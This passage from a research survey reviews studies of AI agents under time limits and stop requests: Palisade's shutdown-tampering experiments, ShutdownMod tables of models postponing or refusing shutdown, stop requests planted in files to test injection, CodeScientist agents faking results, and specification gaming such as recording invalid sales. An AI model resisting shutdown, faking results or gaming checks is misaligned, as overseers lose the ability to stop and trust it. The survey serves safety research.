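Later research agents have clearer limits. In *CodeScientist* (2025), the agent's experiments run in a container that ends them after 7,200 seconds, and the prompt includes this limit. Under the prompt's instructions, an agent that keeps hitting the limit should use less data and note the reduction, but should not change the method. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), the agent may adjust its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is C, the agent can weaken the deadline only to F[0,C] done by changing k.

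A container can guarantee that a run ends by the limit, but not that the work is done by then, so an agent under a strict limit may still fake a result. *CodeScientist* also warns against this in its prompt, because its agents often wrote code that only simulated a procedure they were not sure how to implement.

### Asking an agent to stop

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, ran the best-known early experiments on shutdown. Its researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish showed that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. The main dispute was about conflicting instructions. A model told to finish its work and allow a shutdown cannot always do both, so one that keeps working may have misjudged which instruction takes priority. The office agent's rules for the report and for stopping can conflict in the same way.

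In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested stop requests on a much larger scale and with less ambiguity. They cut short a recording of an agent at work, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. Most requests explicitly told the model to stop all activity. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask the software to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it. A response was non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on with the task.

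The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Biyani and colleagues used 50 recordings from each, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. They also ran a smaller set of 300 tests per model and benchmark in which the requests had no signature and the model could not check who had sent them. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses:

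| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
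| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Most models nearly always complied with signed requests. But Biyani and colleagues count empty or malformed responses as no decision, not as non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek was non-compliant in 8.5% of tests and made no decision in another 20%, so it stopped in only 71.5%. Fable 5 was never non-compliant there, but it stopped in 93.9% of tests.

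The rule G(stop_request → F[0,3] off) treats an agent that fails to answer properly the same as one that refuses. By that standard, the models' failure rate on Terminal-Bench was closer to 10% than to the reported average of 3.6%. The standard may be too harsh, since each model had only one response, or two if it checked the signature, and some might have stopped at the next step.

### Which requests failed, and why

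Compliance varied with the wording of the request. A message that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance on all three sets of recordings. The wording that produced the most was a warning about the token budget on SWE-bench (1.5%), a scheduled shutdown on Terminal-Bench (6.4%) and a plain instruction to stop on SWE-chat (2.7%). Wording made a larger difference for individual models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the requests that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company's systems, but with only 2.3% of those that cancelled the task.

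A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the request, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
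| No reason | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

These are the models' explanations, which may not be the real causes, and some are hard to reconcile with the models' behaviour. Most of the Terminal-Bench responses that called the request suspicious came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine.

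A few models treated a stop request as a deadline, a mistake that a formal specification should prevent. After a message that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The message should have made stop_request true, but Kimi treated it as a smaller k in F[0,k] done and hurried. On SWE-bench, this happened in about 7 of 21,000 tests, all with the budget warning.

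Non-compliance also varied with progress on the task. On SWE-bench, it rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, partly because more models replied that they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, it was highest near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

### Who may ask

The unsigned tests show that it matters which messages are labelled stop_request. Removing the signature and the means to check it raised non-compliance in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In 77% of the non-compliant responses, the model carried on with the task without refusing or postponing the stop. A monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the non-compliant responses.

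A model that obeys every stop request has the opposite problem, because outsiders can stop it too. Biyani and colleagues hid an unsigned stop request in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The models should have ignored it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 tests, Grok 4.6 in 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12. Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. Broadly, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest for an outsider to stop.

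Software outside the agent can avoid this trade-off by deciding whether a request is genuine and setting stop_request itself. An enforcement system such as ContrAgent could then refuse further tool calls, regardless of how the agent classifies the request.

In *ShutdownMod*, the software blocked the models' task commands and recorded their answers, but no running process had to shut down, so the test does not show whether an agent stays off. A reply of "stop" is weaker evidence than an "off" label, and much weaker than off W restart, which requires the agent to stay off until someone restarts it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that persuades its operator never to request a shutdown would count as fully compliant. The stop rule has the same gap, because it is true on every run without a request. The Palisade experiments are more informative here because the models could reach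 the shutdown mechanism.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, their estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. The average for transcripts from real use was 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked no more like evaluations than real use did, though the tested models may have judged differently.

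### How common these behaviours are

Nobody knows how often agents tamper with timers or ignore stop requests in ordinary use. The rates above have clear denominators, but they come from tests, and the kernel tasks in particular reward speed above everything else.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some evidence that the underlying tendency is more general. Models had a chance to game eight tasks, five of which did not involve coding, and every model gamed most of them. None of the tasks had a clock that the model could change, but one had a deadline. On the last day of the quarter, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. "Quota reached by the end of the quarter" then became true without enough real sales, which is a failure of labels. This task was among the three that models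 gamed most often.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

Instructions may reduce gaming, but the results conflict. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues substantially reduced it by telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or by letting them give up on tasks they couldn't complete. But on one METR task, asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

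Collections of incidents are even less suitable for estimating rates. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR took 18 of them from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards. A company that publishes more about its models will therefore appear more often, even if its models behave no worse. None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

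Most of these tests also end when the run ends, so they cannot measure an agent's influence after a deadline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on a security incident at OpenAI, confirms that information that agents left on a shared message board outlasted their individual runs.
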